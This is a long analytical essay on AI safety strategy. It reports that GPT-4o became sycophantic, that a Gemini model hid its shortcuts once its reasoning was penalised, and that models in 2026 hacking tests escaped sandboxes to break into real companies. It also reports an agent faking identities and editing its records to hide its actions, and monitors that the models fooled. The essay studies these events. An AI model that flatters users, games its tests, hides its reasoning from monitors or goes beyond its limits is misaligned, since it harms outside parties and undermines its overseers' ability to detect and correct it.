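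Independence is the weakest assumption, as it was for Ariane 5's backup unit. Suppose one misaligned model in a hundred can recognise tests and behave well in all of them. Six tests would then be hardly better than two, because adding more could never bring *s* below 1%. Bowman therefore wants researchers who know all the tests to build misaligned models designed to pass them. If they succeed, the tests need improving. Failure would be only indirect evidence of safety, since the researchers can try only a few of the many ways a model might be misaligned.

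The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats each attempt as independent of earlier ones. Developers who find the real cause of a fault make the next attempt more likely to succeed, although removing only the symptom may make the fault harder to detect.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, with a fault that its tests had missed, and corrected it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

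The update had generally done well in OpenAI's tests of mathematics, programming, conversation and personality, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the release process included no test for it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the expert testers' impressions and released the update.

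OpenAI first suggested that several changes, each of which had looked helpful alone, may have caused the problem together. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point less than a frank one on the main reward but 2 points more on user ratings. If ratings have a weight of *w* and the main reward has a weight of 1 − *w*, the flattering answer scores higher overall when 2*w* > 1 − *w*, or when *w* is more than one third. Now suppose *w* starts at 0.1 and two separate changes each add 0.15. Either change alone raises *w* to 0.25, so testing them separately would not reveal a problem, but together they raise it to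 0.4, and the flattering answer scores higher.

The trial with users was a poor check because it measured whether people were pleased, which was almost the same thing the new reward measured. A model that had learned to please people would therefore do well in it.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night its staff changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives, which reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if testers' judgement was the only evidence, and that it planned to let volunteers try some updates first.

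This is a good example of iterative deployment working, because the fault was visible and reversible. OpenAI could reverse it partly because it ran the model on its own computers and had kept the old version. People who had already acted on bad advice could not undo what they had done so easily. Wentworth had warned three years earlier that training on people's ratings favours whatever the raters overlook, so researchers could have predicted the type of fault from theory, but not which combination of changes would be too much.

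The fault in the update was also easy to catch because the change was so large. If the update had made GPT-4o only slightly more flattering, users would probably still have liked it in the trial, and OpenAI might have kept it.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Developers can also look for faults in what reasoning models write before they answer. Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the safety documents for a Google model released in October 2026, reports that Google considers reading this reasoning one of its most effective monitoring techniques. The technique works only while the model keeps writing down what it is doing.

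Suppose a model can earn a reward by taking a shortcut, such as writing a program that passes its tests without doing the job, but loses some of that reward if it mentions the shortcut in its reasoning. It can avoid the penalty by doing the task properly or by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. Training can favour the second option because the model keeps the full reward for the shortcut.

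Google described an accidental experiment of this kind, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts acted on a model's written reasoning during a small training run that was not part of any product. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its finished solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

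If the 26% increase reflects the actual number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who monitored only the model's words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them, though it does not show that the penalty caused the additional shortcuts. In a passage Zvi quotes, Google says it avoids training models directly against its monitors so that the models' reasoning remains useful for finding misalignment.

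Other companies have made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its training signal in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident. OpenAI found that automatic graders had been able to see the reasoning of some of its models, but concluded that this had not made the models harder to monitor. An outside reviewer mostly agreed in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The effect of such exposure therefore probably depends on how strongly the reward discourages a model from mentioning something.

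As in the 737 MAX case, these accidents happened even though developers knew about the danger. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) describes a tentative industry consensus that readable reasoning is worth preserving.

Google could see the effect because it also checked the finished solutions, instead of relying only on the model's reasoning. This supports Bowman's case for using several independent tests. But Google's researchers knew what these shortcuts looked like in a solution. A type of fault that nobody had thought of would have been much harder to find.

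### Wentworth's argument about hidden faults

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, a software executive's bonus led programmers to stop reporting errors, and the penalty on reasoning had the same effect. Wentworth thinks one of the most likely ways for AGI to go wrong is for a company to notice a problem and try to train it away without addressing its cause. The problem might then survive in a form that is harder to see.

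Repeated correction can remove most of the faults testers see while leaving the ones they cannot see. Suppose a model has 100 faults, 10 of them hidden from testers, and each round of training removes half of the visible ones. After five rounds, about 3 visible faults and all 10 hidden ones remain. The hidden share has risen from 10% to almost 80%, but the model is still much better than before. Training can also turn visible faults into hidden ones, as it did in Google's run. This is worse because testers see the same improvement while the total number of faults falls more slowly or not at all.

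Wentworth considers the objection that the argument proves too much, since real organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time and humanity has survived. He replies that people do hide problems, which often become public only after a disaster, and that humanity survived because it is hard to wipe out a species with twentieth-century technology.

This reply makes the argument depend on how powerful AI becomes. People made aircraft, medicines and software much safer despite hidden faults, because survivable failures exposed the faults. Organisations also face outside checks, such as competitors, courts and journalists. If AI failures stay survivable, Wentworth's argument gives a reason to expect some nasty surprises, but not extinction.

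Developers could ask another AI to look for the faults they miss. Wentworth doubts this would be enough, and gives the example of a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder by an unfamiliar process involving a dung heap. One AI adviser tells the lord the powder will explode, and another says the process is a ritual for seeing distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to judge between them, and could test the first claim only by mixing explosives at home on the instructions of an AI that may not be friendly.

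The example fits some questions about AI better than others. A proof checker can settle whether Claude's formal proofs are valid, but no similar tool can check whether a model has good aims. On that question, developers are in much the same position as the lord.

### What has improved since

Newer models misbehave less in tests. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users about two weeks after describing the run. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that the new model made about half as many unsupported claims as Gemini 4 Argon. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer work, it tried to cheat 0.4% of the time and never succeeded. When Google's teams used it for programming, alerts about serious misbehaviour fell by almost 80%.

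Gray Swan, an AI security company, measured how often models cheat across 25 scenarios. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, while several other companies' models had rates above 10%. If each opportunity to cheat were independent, a model with a 0.8% rate would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

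Both sides can explain these figures. On the engineering-first view, developers saw models cheating, changed the training and reduced the cheating. Wentworth would ask how much of the cheating had become harder to detect. Google's monitors check what a model does as well as what it writes, so Carbon could not have avoided every alert by leaving things out of its reasoning. However, Zvi reports that Argon was much more likely than earlier Gemini models to detect when it was being tested. He also reports that it could often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it had a motive, though doing so made it worse at hard tasks.

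Researchers may soon be able to measure how much of this improvement is real. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical method for identifying which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could apply it to silent cheating to check whether a correction removed the fault or favoured models that hid it.

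### The argument from "before" and "after"

Suppose developers did all this well and produced a model with no serious faults, hidden or visible. The theory-first side would still doubt that their methods would work on a superintelligent system. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, divides AI development into two periods. Before, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction. After, it could do so if it wanted to. The argument can be put as four premises and a conclusion:

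1. The AI systems that people can safely test are too weak to cause an irreversible catastrophe, whatever their aims.
2. A strong enough system, or group of systems, could cause one.
3. Weak and strong systems differ in ways that affect how they behave. In particular, only a strong system sees a real opportunity to take over.
4. People can apply what they learn from weak systems to strong ones only by relying on a theory of how AI changes in between, and they cannot fully test that theory on weak systems.
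5. The first full test of the theory is therefore also the first one that must not fail.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a colleague called Bob the dictator of a country. If you first made him mock dictator of a town and he behaved well, you would learn little about what he would do with an army, because the townspeople are watching him and can still overpower him.

Testers could try to make the trial more realistic by convincing an AI that it could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI fooled this way is weaker than the one people need to worry about, and that being told about a weapon is different from building one and understanding how it works. A strong AI might also design its own successors, whose internal workings could be unlike anything researchers had studied.

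Yudkowsky and Soares use Newton's physics to show how badly a successful theory can fail in new conditions. They imagine aliens who offer humanity great wealth for making a delivery to another star, but will destroy humanity if the delivery fails. Newton's laws had passed almost every test, and the main warning that something was missing was a tiny unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. Yet at 90% of the speed of light, a spacecraft has more than three times the kinetic energy that Newton's formula gives. They doubt that any regulator would have cancelled the mission because of the drift.

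Newton's laws also worked well enough to get astronauts to the Moon, so new conditions do not always make a theory fail. The result depends on how far the conditions have changed and in what respect. For Newton's laws, the important quantity is speed compared with the speed of light, and physicists can now calculate the error at any speed. AI researchers do not know what the equivalent quantity is for alignment.

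### What a first critical try implies

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates several claims that people tend to combine when they talk about getting alignment right the first time. He points out that drinking from a new bottle of water is a first critical try, because if it contained a deadly poison, you could not learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this, because poison is so unlikely. An irreversible failure can still be unlikely, so the theory-first side also needs a reason to expect alignment to fail.

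Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get difficult things right first time, as with the first Moon landing. They do it by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. In May 1969, two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface and came back.

Developers could therefore learn a lot before the critical try, even though they must succeed on it. For example, they might catch a weaker system attempting to take over and study why it did so. Yudkowsky and Soares do not deny that such experiments provide information, but they doubt it will be enough. That doubt rests on a claim about how similar the two periods are, which needs its own evidence because the finality of the last test is not evidence for it.

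Bad behavior in early tests is also stronger evidence than good behavior, because a model with bad aims might behave well too. If a weak model behaves badly when it thinks nobody is watching, that is a strong reason not to give a more capable version real power.

### Can many small steps replace one leap?

Barak answers that developers never have to go directly from today's models to a superintelligence, since each lesson has to hold only for the next model. Whether smaller steps help depends on how the risk changes with step size. Suppose one large step has a small risk *R* that alignment fails to carry over, and developers divide that step into ten equal ones.

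- If risk is proportional to the size of the step, each small step has a risk of *R*/10, and the total is still about *R*.
- If risk is proportional to the square of the size, each small step has a risk of *R*/100, and the total falls to about *R*/10.
- If all the risk comes from crossing one threshold, one of the ten steps still carries the whole of *R*.

Smaller steps also let developers stop, look for faults and use what they find before continuing. This calculation leaves out that advantage, which could reduce the risk in all three cases, provided the earlier failures are visible and survivable.

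Yudkowsky and Soares have something like the third case in mind, because at some point the opportunity to take over becomes real. Carlsmith notes that people might not recognise that moment. But he also thinks they may be able to prevent any single AI from getting that opportunity by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop it.

Responding to an AI system that misbehaves may require other AI systems, for example to defend computers against a superhuman hacker, but the defenders might join the attacker. Carlsmith distinguishes this from a case in which many AI systems seek power without coordinating. People might lose control if they all did so within a few days, but if the attempts were six months apart, people would have time to deal with one and recover before the next. Spreading power among many systems can replace a single critical try with several survivable failures, but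 only if the systems do not fail together.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not think that having superintelligent systems police one another avoids the problem, because that plan would also have to work the first time people depended on it, and people could test it beforehand only on weaker systems. They also think nobody knows how to make any of the superintelligent systems care about people.

### Which premises each side disputes

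Both sides largely accept the first premise. AI models that broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026 did limited damage, though the incidents show that testing even a weak model can harm outsiders. Carlsmith thinks the second premise is not obviously true of any single AI, and that people should try to make it false. Contests between the strongest models and well-equipped defenders would be relevant evidence, especially if the defenders did not depend on copies of the same model.

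People disagree most about the third premise. OpenAI expects lessons from one model to help with the next. Bowman expects early human-level AI researchers to differ from current models in degree, but accepts that the plan's assumptions will probably start to fail with systems far beyond that level. Bowman and MIRI therefore disagree less about superintelligence than about whether human-level AI can help people prepare for it.

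Researchers can partly test the fourth premise on past generations of models. They could study one model, write down how they expect the next to behave in situations neither has encountered, and then check. Correct predictions across several large jumps in ability would give people more reason to trust the theory behind them, while repeated failures would strengthen the case for waiting. This exercise would not test the final step, when a model first has a real opportunity to take over.

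Existing experiments suggest that such predictions would be difficult. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes two studies in which researchers trained models to do something bad and then looked at how far the effect spread. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and were surprised when it became immoral in general. For instance, it advised a bored user to take random expired medicines.

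In August 2026 Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. It cheated on other graded tasks too, but in ordinary use it was no worse than the normal model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, but the researchers could get it to do both when they told it that it would be graded and made the grader easy to see.

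This supports the third premise, because the model's behavior in one setting poorly predicted its behavior in another. But the researchers also found by experiment which feature of the setting caused the difference, using a model too weak to cause a catastrophe.

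## Safety tests in 2026 that broke into real systems

Developers can safely learn from testing an AI model only if the test itself does little harm. Several tests in 2026 did not meet that condition. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into real companies' computer systems while being tested on their ability to hack.

### Why testers switch safeguards off

Companies release their models with classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and replies and block those that look like hacking. If the classifiers were on during a test, a model able to break into a bank might score zero because a classifier blocked its first attempt. Its developers would then underestimate what it could do for someone who got past the classifier.

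AISI explains in its *Incident Report* that it switches these filters off to measure a model's full ability, and that it has allowed internet access because real attackers have it. CyberScoop reports that Irregular, the testing company, considers controlled internet access essential for some realistic tests.

These tests give a hard goal and fewer safeguards to a model whose ability nobody yet knows. Anthropic gives two further reasons for concern in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026): hacking tests favour persistence and ingenuity in getting round obstacles, and testers run them many thousands of times. If each run has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past the barriers, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 runs will do so.

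### OpenAI's test and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software security flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. OpenAI uses the results to help decide what safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI (2026) says it left out the classifiers it uses in its products and relied on an isolated environment to contain the models. The models escaped that environment, reached the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

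| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | OpenAI's models break into part of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces an attack by an AI system it cannot identify |
| 19 | OpenAI's monitoring detects suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 | OpenAI connects this activity with the attack, informs Hugging Face and stops the test |
| 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses its models' role |

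The models were trying to cheat on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 AI agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task, and that the attack faded as their test runs ended.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI later found that the agents had also downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

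Hugging Face staff asked leading commercial models to analyse records of the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff used a downloadable model instead.

OpenAI had already had warnings. Its later technical report describes an alert on 27 June about suspicious activity during the same kind of test. The staff on call decided that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service. It took the service offline, fixed the known weaknesses and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet by another route. The engineers who returned the Comet to service after the crash near Elba had likewise fixed the faults they could think of but missed the important one.

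Some of the test's tasks may have been impossible, which made cheating more likely. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was almost 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Training had also encouraged this behaviour. When a training task was broken or lacked the right tools, models sometimes completed it by going outside the limits and were rewarded for it. OpenAI found that this became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. Models also sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the automatic grader, though OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers.

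OpenAI withdrew the research model, stopped training it, and tightened its controls even though this slowed its research. In the longer term, it plans to put several independent barriers around risky tests and extend automatic monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing. If staff receive a severe alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI developed the monitoring after learning what this attack looked like.

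### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs, and by the next day it had found three incidents. It published them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in records that the first search had missed, and disclosed it in September.

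In all four cases, testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the test environment had left the connection open. Claude was running without its usual safeguards against hacking, and its task was to break into a machine and retrieve secret information.

| Claude model | What it did to real systems | How it responded to signs that they were real |
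|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside organisations' systems | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data | Recognised the company as real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
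| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Eventually decided that the company was real and stopped |

In July Anthropic judged the first three incidents to be closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It noted that the newest of the three models had stopped, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better.

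By September Anthropic had changed its mind about both points. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various moments in the incident and altered the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made it mention possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the earlier steps, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic therefore thinks the model interpreted the evidence in a way that let it carry on. The internal model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

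Anthropic judged the models' conduct reckless and misaligned, but found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. It also believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. Testers could have discovered that they were online by checking the connection beforehand, much as a turntable test would have exposed the fault in Ariane 5.

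When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the two newer models took such actions only after saying that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true, so the experiment cannot show how they would behave on the real internet.

Anthropic also tried several monitors on the original records. One type, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's statements about a simulation misled the monitor too. This is an example of the problem with Bowman's bumpers plan, which is that several tests add little protection if the same thing can fool them all.

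### Meta, Google and the UK institute

Irregular built the environments in all four Anthropic incidents, and its mistakes also affected other developers. In August Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had exploited a weakness in another company's systems after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that the model made changes inside the other company's system. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website during a test at Irregular because the site's name matched the fictional target's.

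Google's incident became public later. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, and that Irregular told Google about it in late July. Google confirmed the incident in September, only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Google said it had not needed to disclose the incident because the model had stopped each time it recognised a real target and had done no damage.

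AISI also had an incident, in a test where it had deliberately allowed internet access. It ran one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent created false identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. When someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anthropic found no concealment in its own four incidents, but that finding does not hold for every test of its models.

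The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed it on 28 July and contained it within about an hour, and AISI has found no harm from it. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Barak argues that each lesson has to hold only for the next model, but this depends on people checking whether the lesson still holds.

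### The case for continuing to test

Supporters of the engineering-first position can point out that all these failures were survivable, since the companies could replace credentials, rebuild machines and carry on. OpenAI's disclosure also helped reveal, within about a week, a mistake that affected four companies. OpenAI published its account on 21 July, Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI of the other incident on 29 July.

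Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before each test that the environment is offline, check that the task is possible, and monitor the model as it works. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that the model has no access may be false.

Nobody had predicted that hundreds of agents would try to improve their test scores by attacking a company that hosts datasets, although people had warned for years about reward hacking, and Yudkowsky had described an AI breaking into computers over the internet. OpenAI learned how communication between agents, impossible tasks and long periods of work could combine by seeing it happen.

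This process works only if companies publish enough for others to check. Google stayed silent for almost two months after Irregular informed it. A critic quoted by The Record said outsiders could not verify anything in Irregular's account. The Decoder reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has called for independent investigations, which aviation already has.

### The case for understanding first

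The theory-first side can answer that a survivable outcome was partly luck, because the developers foresaw neither what the models would do nor how far they could reach. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and AISI says it did not anticipate how far its agents would go. Katie Moussouris, a security expert interviewed in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026), was surprised that the companies had not been watching such tests in real time.

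OpenAI and Anthropic were also slow to notice the intrusions. OpenAI detected suspicious activity six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, when Hugging Face had already stopped the attack and announced it. Anthropic took about seven months to find its earliest incident. When it published its first three incidents, it had managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

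A stronger model could do much more during such a delay. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several of its cases and depended on human vigilance, which might not stop a more capable agent. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter warning that the same gaps in testing could let a future model compromise critical infrastructure or financial systems.

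Engineering-first supporters can reply that most of the incidents had ordinary causes and simple remedies. The testers at Irregular left a connection open by mistake, and AISI chose to leave one open. But testers neglected these precautions partly because earlier models had not required them, so their experience with weaker systems left them less prepared for stronger ones. Amodei has since argued for slower development, according to TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing*.

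### What the tests show about containment

None of these incidents was a takeoff, because no system improved itself. OpenAI had started the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the attack faded when their runs ended, whereas the Morris worm kept making new copies of itself. The agents shared what they found, which gave the group more access to other people's computers but did not make the underlying model more intelligent. The closest thing to a feedback loop was in training, where rewards for breaking the rules made models break them more often, and OpenAI could interrupt that loop by stopping the training.

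The incidents are better evidence about whether people can contain a model while they learn from it. The cases at Irregular and AISI provide little evidence about how strong a barrier has to be, since the models already had internet access. OpenAI's case matters most because its models got past barriers meant to contain them.

The barriers around a hacking test are mostly software, and the test measures how well a model can break software. The models whose hacking ability developers most need to measure are therefore also the hardest to contain. The water tank that investigators built to test the Comet airliner did not have this problem, because putting a stronger aircraft in it did not weaken the tank.

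Testers can disconnect the test environment completely, as AISI did with Zero Energy. This makes the test safer but less realistic, because an offline test may miss what a model could do with the internet.

Testers also have to choose the barriers before they know how capable the model is. AISI's forecasts of hacking ability were repeatedly too low, so a barrier built for the expected model may be too weak for the actual one. The physicists who asked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere faced the same difficulty, and deliberately overestimated how easily nitrogen would burn. Testers can likewise assume that a model is much better at hacking than they expect, but to decide how much better, they would need some theory of what the next model might be able to do.

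## AI systems that help build their successors

Developers already use AI models to write code, run experiments and analyse results for the next generation, much as Tallinn predicted in 2011. They use models like those that broke into real systems in 2026, though none of those models used that access to improve itself. Each of these development tasks is ordinary, but if together they made each generation speed up work on the next, a takeoff could begin without anyone deciding to start one.

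### When research speeds itself up

Whether this can happen depends largely on what economists call the returns to research, or *r*. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much useful AI work developers get from a fixed set of computers.

Suppose AI does all the research and the computers stay the same. Each time efficiency doubles, those computers can run twice as many AI researchers. By the definition of *r*, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> for each doubling of efficiency, so each doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much work as the one before. Because twice as many researchers do that work, each doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup> times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

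| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 4 months | 8 days | 20 months |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 1 year | 256 years | More than 500 years |

Ten doublings would make software about 1,000 times as efficient. With an *r* of 0.5, research keeps adding the same amount of efficiency every month, which is a shrinking share of the total. With an *r* of 2, the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that the formula gives an unlimited number of doublings within 21 months. That is impossible, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that physical limits must eventually push *r* below 1, but nobody knows how much progress would come before then.

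AI could greatly increase the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do what a human researcher does in a day. Once AI is as good as an expert and costs no more to run than it does now, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, but leading AI companies currently employ only thousands.

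### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing past growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort, using data from when people did the research. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a value of 1.25, which Erdil and colleagues found in areas such as computer vision and computer chess. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) draws on the same research and calls the evidence for accelerating growth inconclusive, but recommends preparing for that possibility.

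Chan and colleagues use work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose best estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% range includes values below 1 in two of the areas, and in one it goes down to 0.38. Using the averages, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, AI progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

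That calculation assumes that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That figure seems too high, because researchers often duplicate one another's work. If doubling the researchers only doubled the pace and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about two years.

A newer estimate is much closer to the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) measures mainly how much computing a finished model needs to reach a given score, which relates more directly to how many AI researchers a company could run. This kind of efficiency has grown about 2.51-fold a year, while research staff have grown about 2.36-fold, giving an *r* of about 1.07. Starting from the same 4.5-month doubling time, a tenfold speed-up would need about 51 doublings and take nearly eight years. That many doublings would make software two quadrillion times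 as efficient, so physical limits would probably stop the process long before then.

The published estimates of *r* are therefore compatible with anything from a gradual slowdown to a hard takeoff. They could be too high, because the number of computers grew rapidly over the same years and may account for some of the progress credited to researchers. But most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

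### What could hold the research back

The simple model allows for ideas getting harder to find, but assumes they get harder at a steady rate. If the easier ideas suddenly ran out, AI research could stall as Eurisko did.

It also leaves out experiments, which use a lot of computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A million AI researchers would be of little use if they had to wait for the same chips. The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce runaway progress if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they do, since developers can often predict the results of large runs from small ones.

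Better choices about which research to pursue could also make limited computing go further. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI systems were better than human experts at predicting which ideas would work and which next steps were worth taking. The AI systems did better only in some situations, and choosing a good next step is a narrower task than deciding what a company should research. Still, the results weaken the argument that only people have the judgement to use scarce computing well.

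AI may be unable to automate some research tasks. If it did 90% of the research instantly and people did the other 10% at their usual speed, research could be at most ten times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bottlenecks to produce "growth spurts". For example, if running a model involves two processes that cost the same and AI can improve only one, making that process free would only halve the total cost. Progress would then stop until someone improved the other process.

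Time is another limit, because a large training run can take three months or more. Developers can partly get around this by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, but nobody knows how much a model can improve this way.

### How much of the research AI does now

Claude's share of Anthropic's approved code, which had passed 80% by May 2026, says little about who had the ideas.

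Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* attempts a broader measure. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic rated AI's role on a scale from 0 (no part in the work) to 5 (works without people). At level 4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic examined internal records, including Slack messages, and estimated that Claude worked at this level on 26% of AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude collaborated with people or led on more than 90% of the work. It did not reach level 5 in any area.

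This is a large change in six months, but the measure is a prototype. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI-generated work carries risk. The estimate also measures how much of the work Claude led rather than how important that work was, and leading a routine quarter of the work could matter much less than making a few important decisions.

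OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI effort for every workday of their own. Fewer researchers came to the office hours that teams held to help them fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

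### Why more code does not mean equally fast progress

Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 50 hours of other work and about 6 hours of coding, so it finishes 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would finish only twice as fast.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argued that this implies each researcher gets more than twice as much done. If coding were half of the work and the other half could not speed up at all, researchers would have had no use for more than twice as much code. They produced eight times as much, so they had presumably found ways to use code in place of other work.

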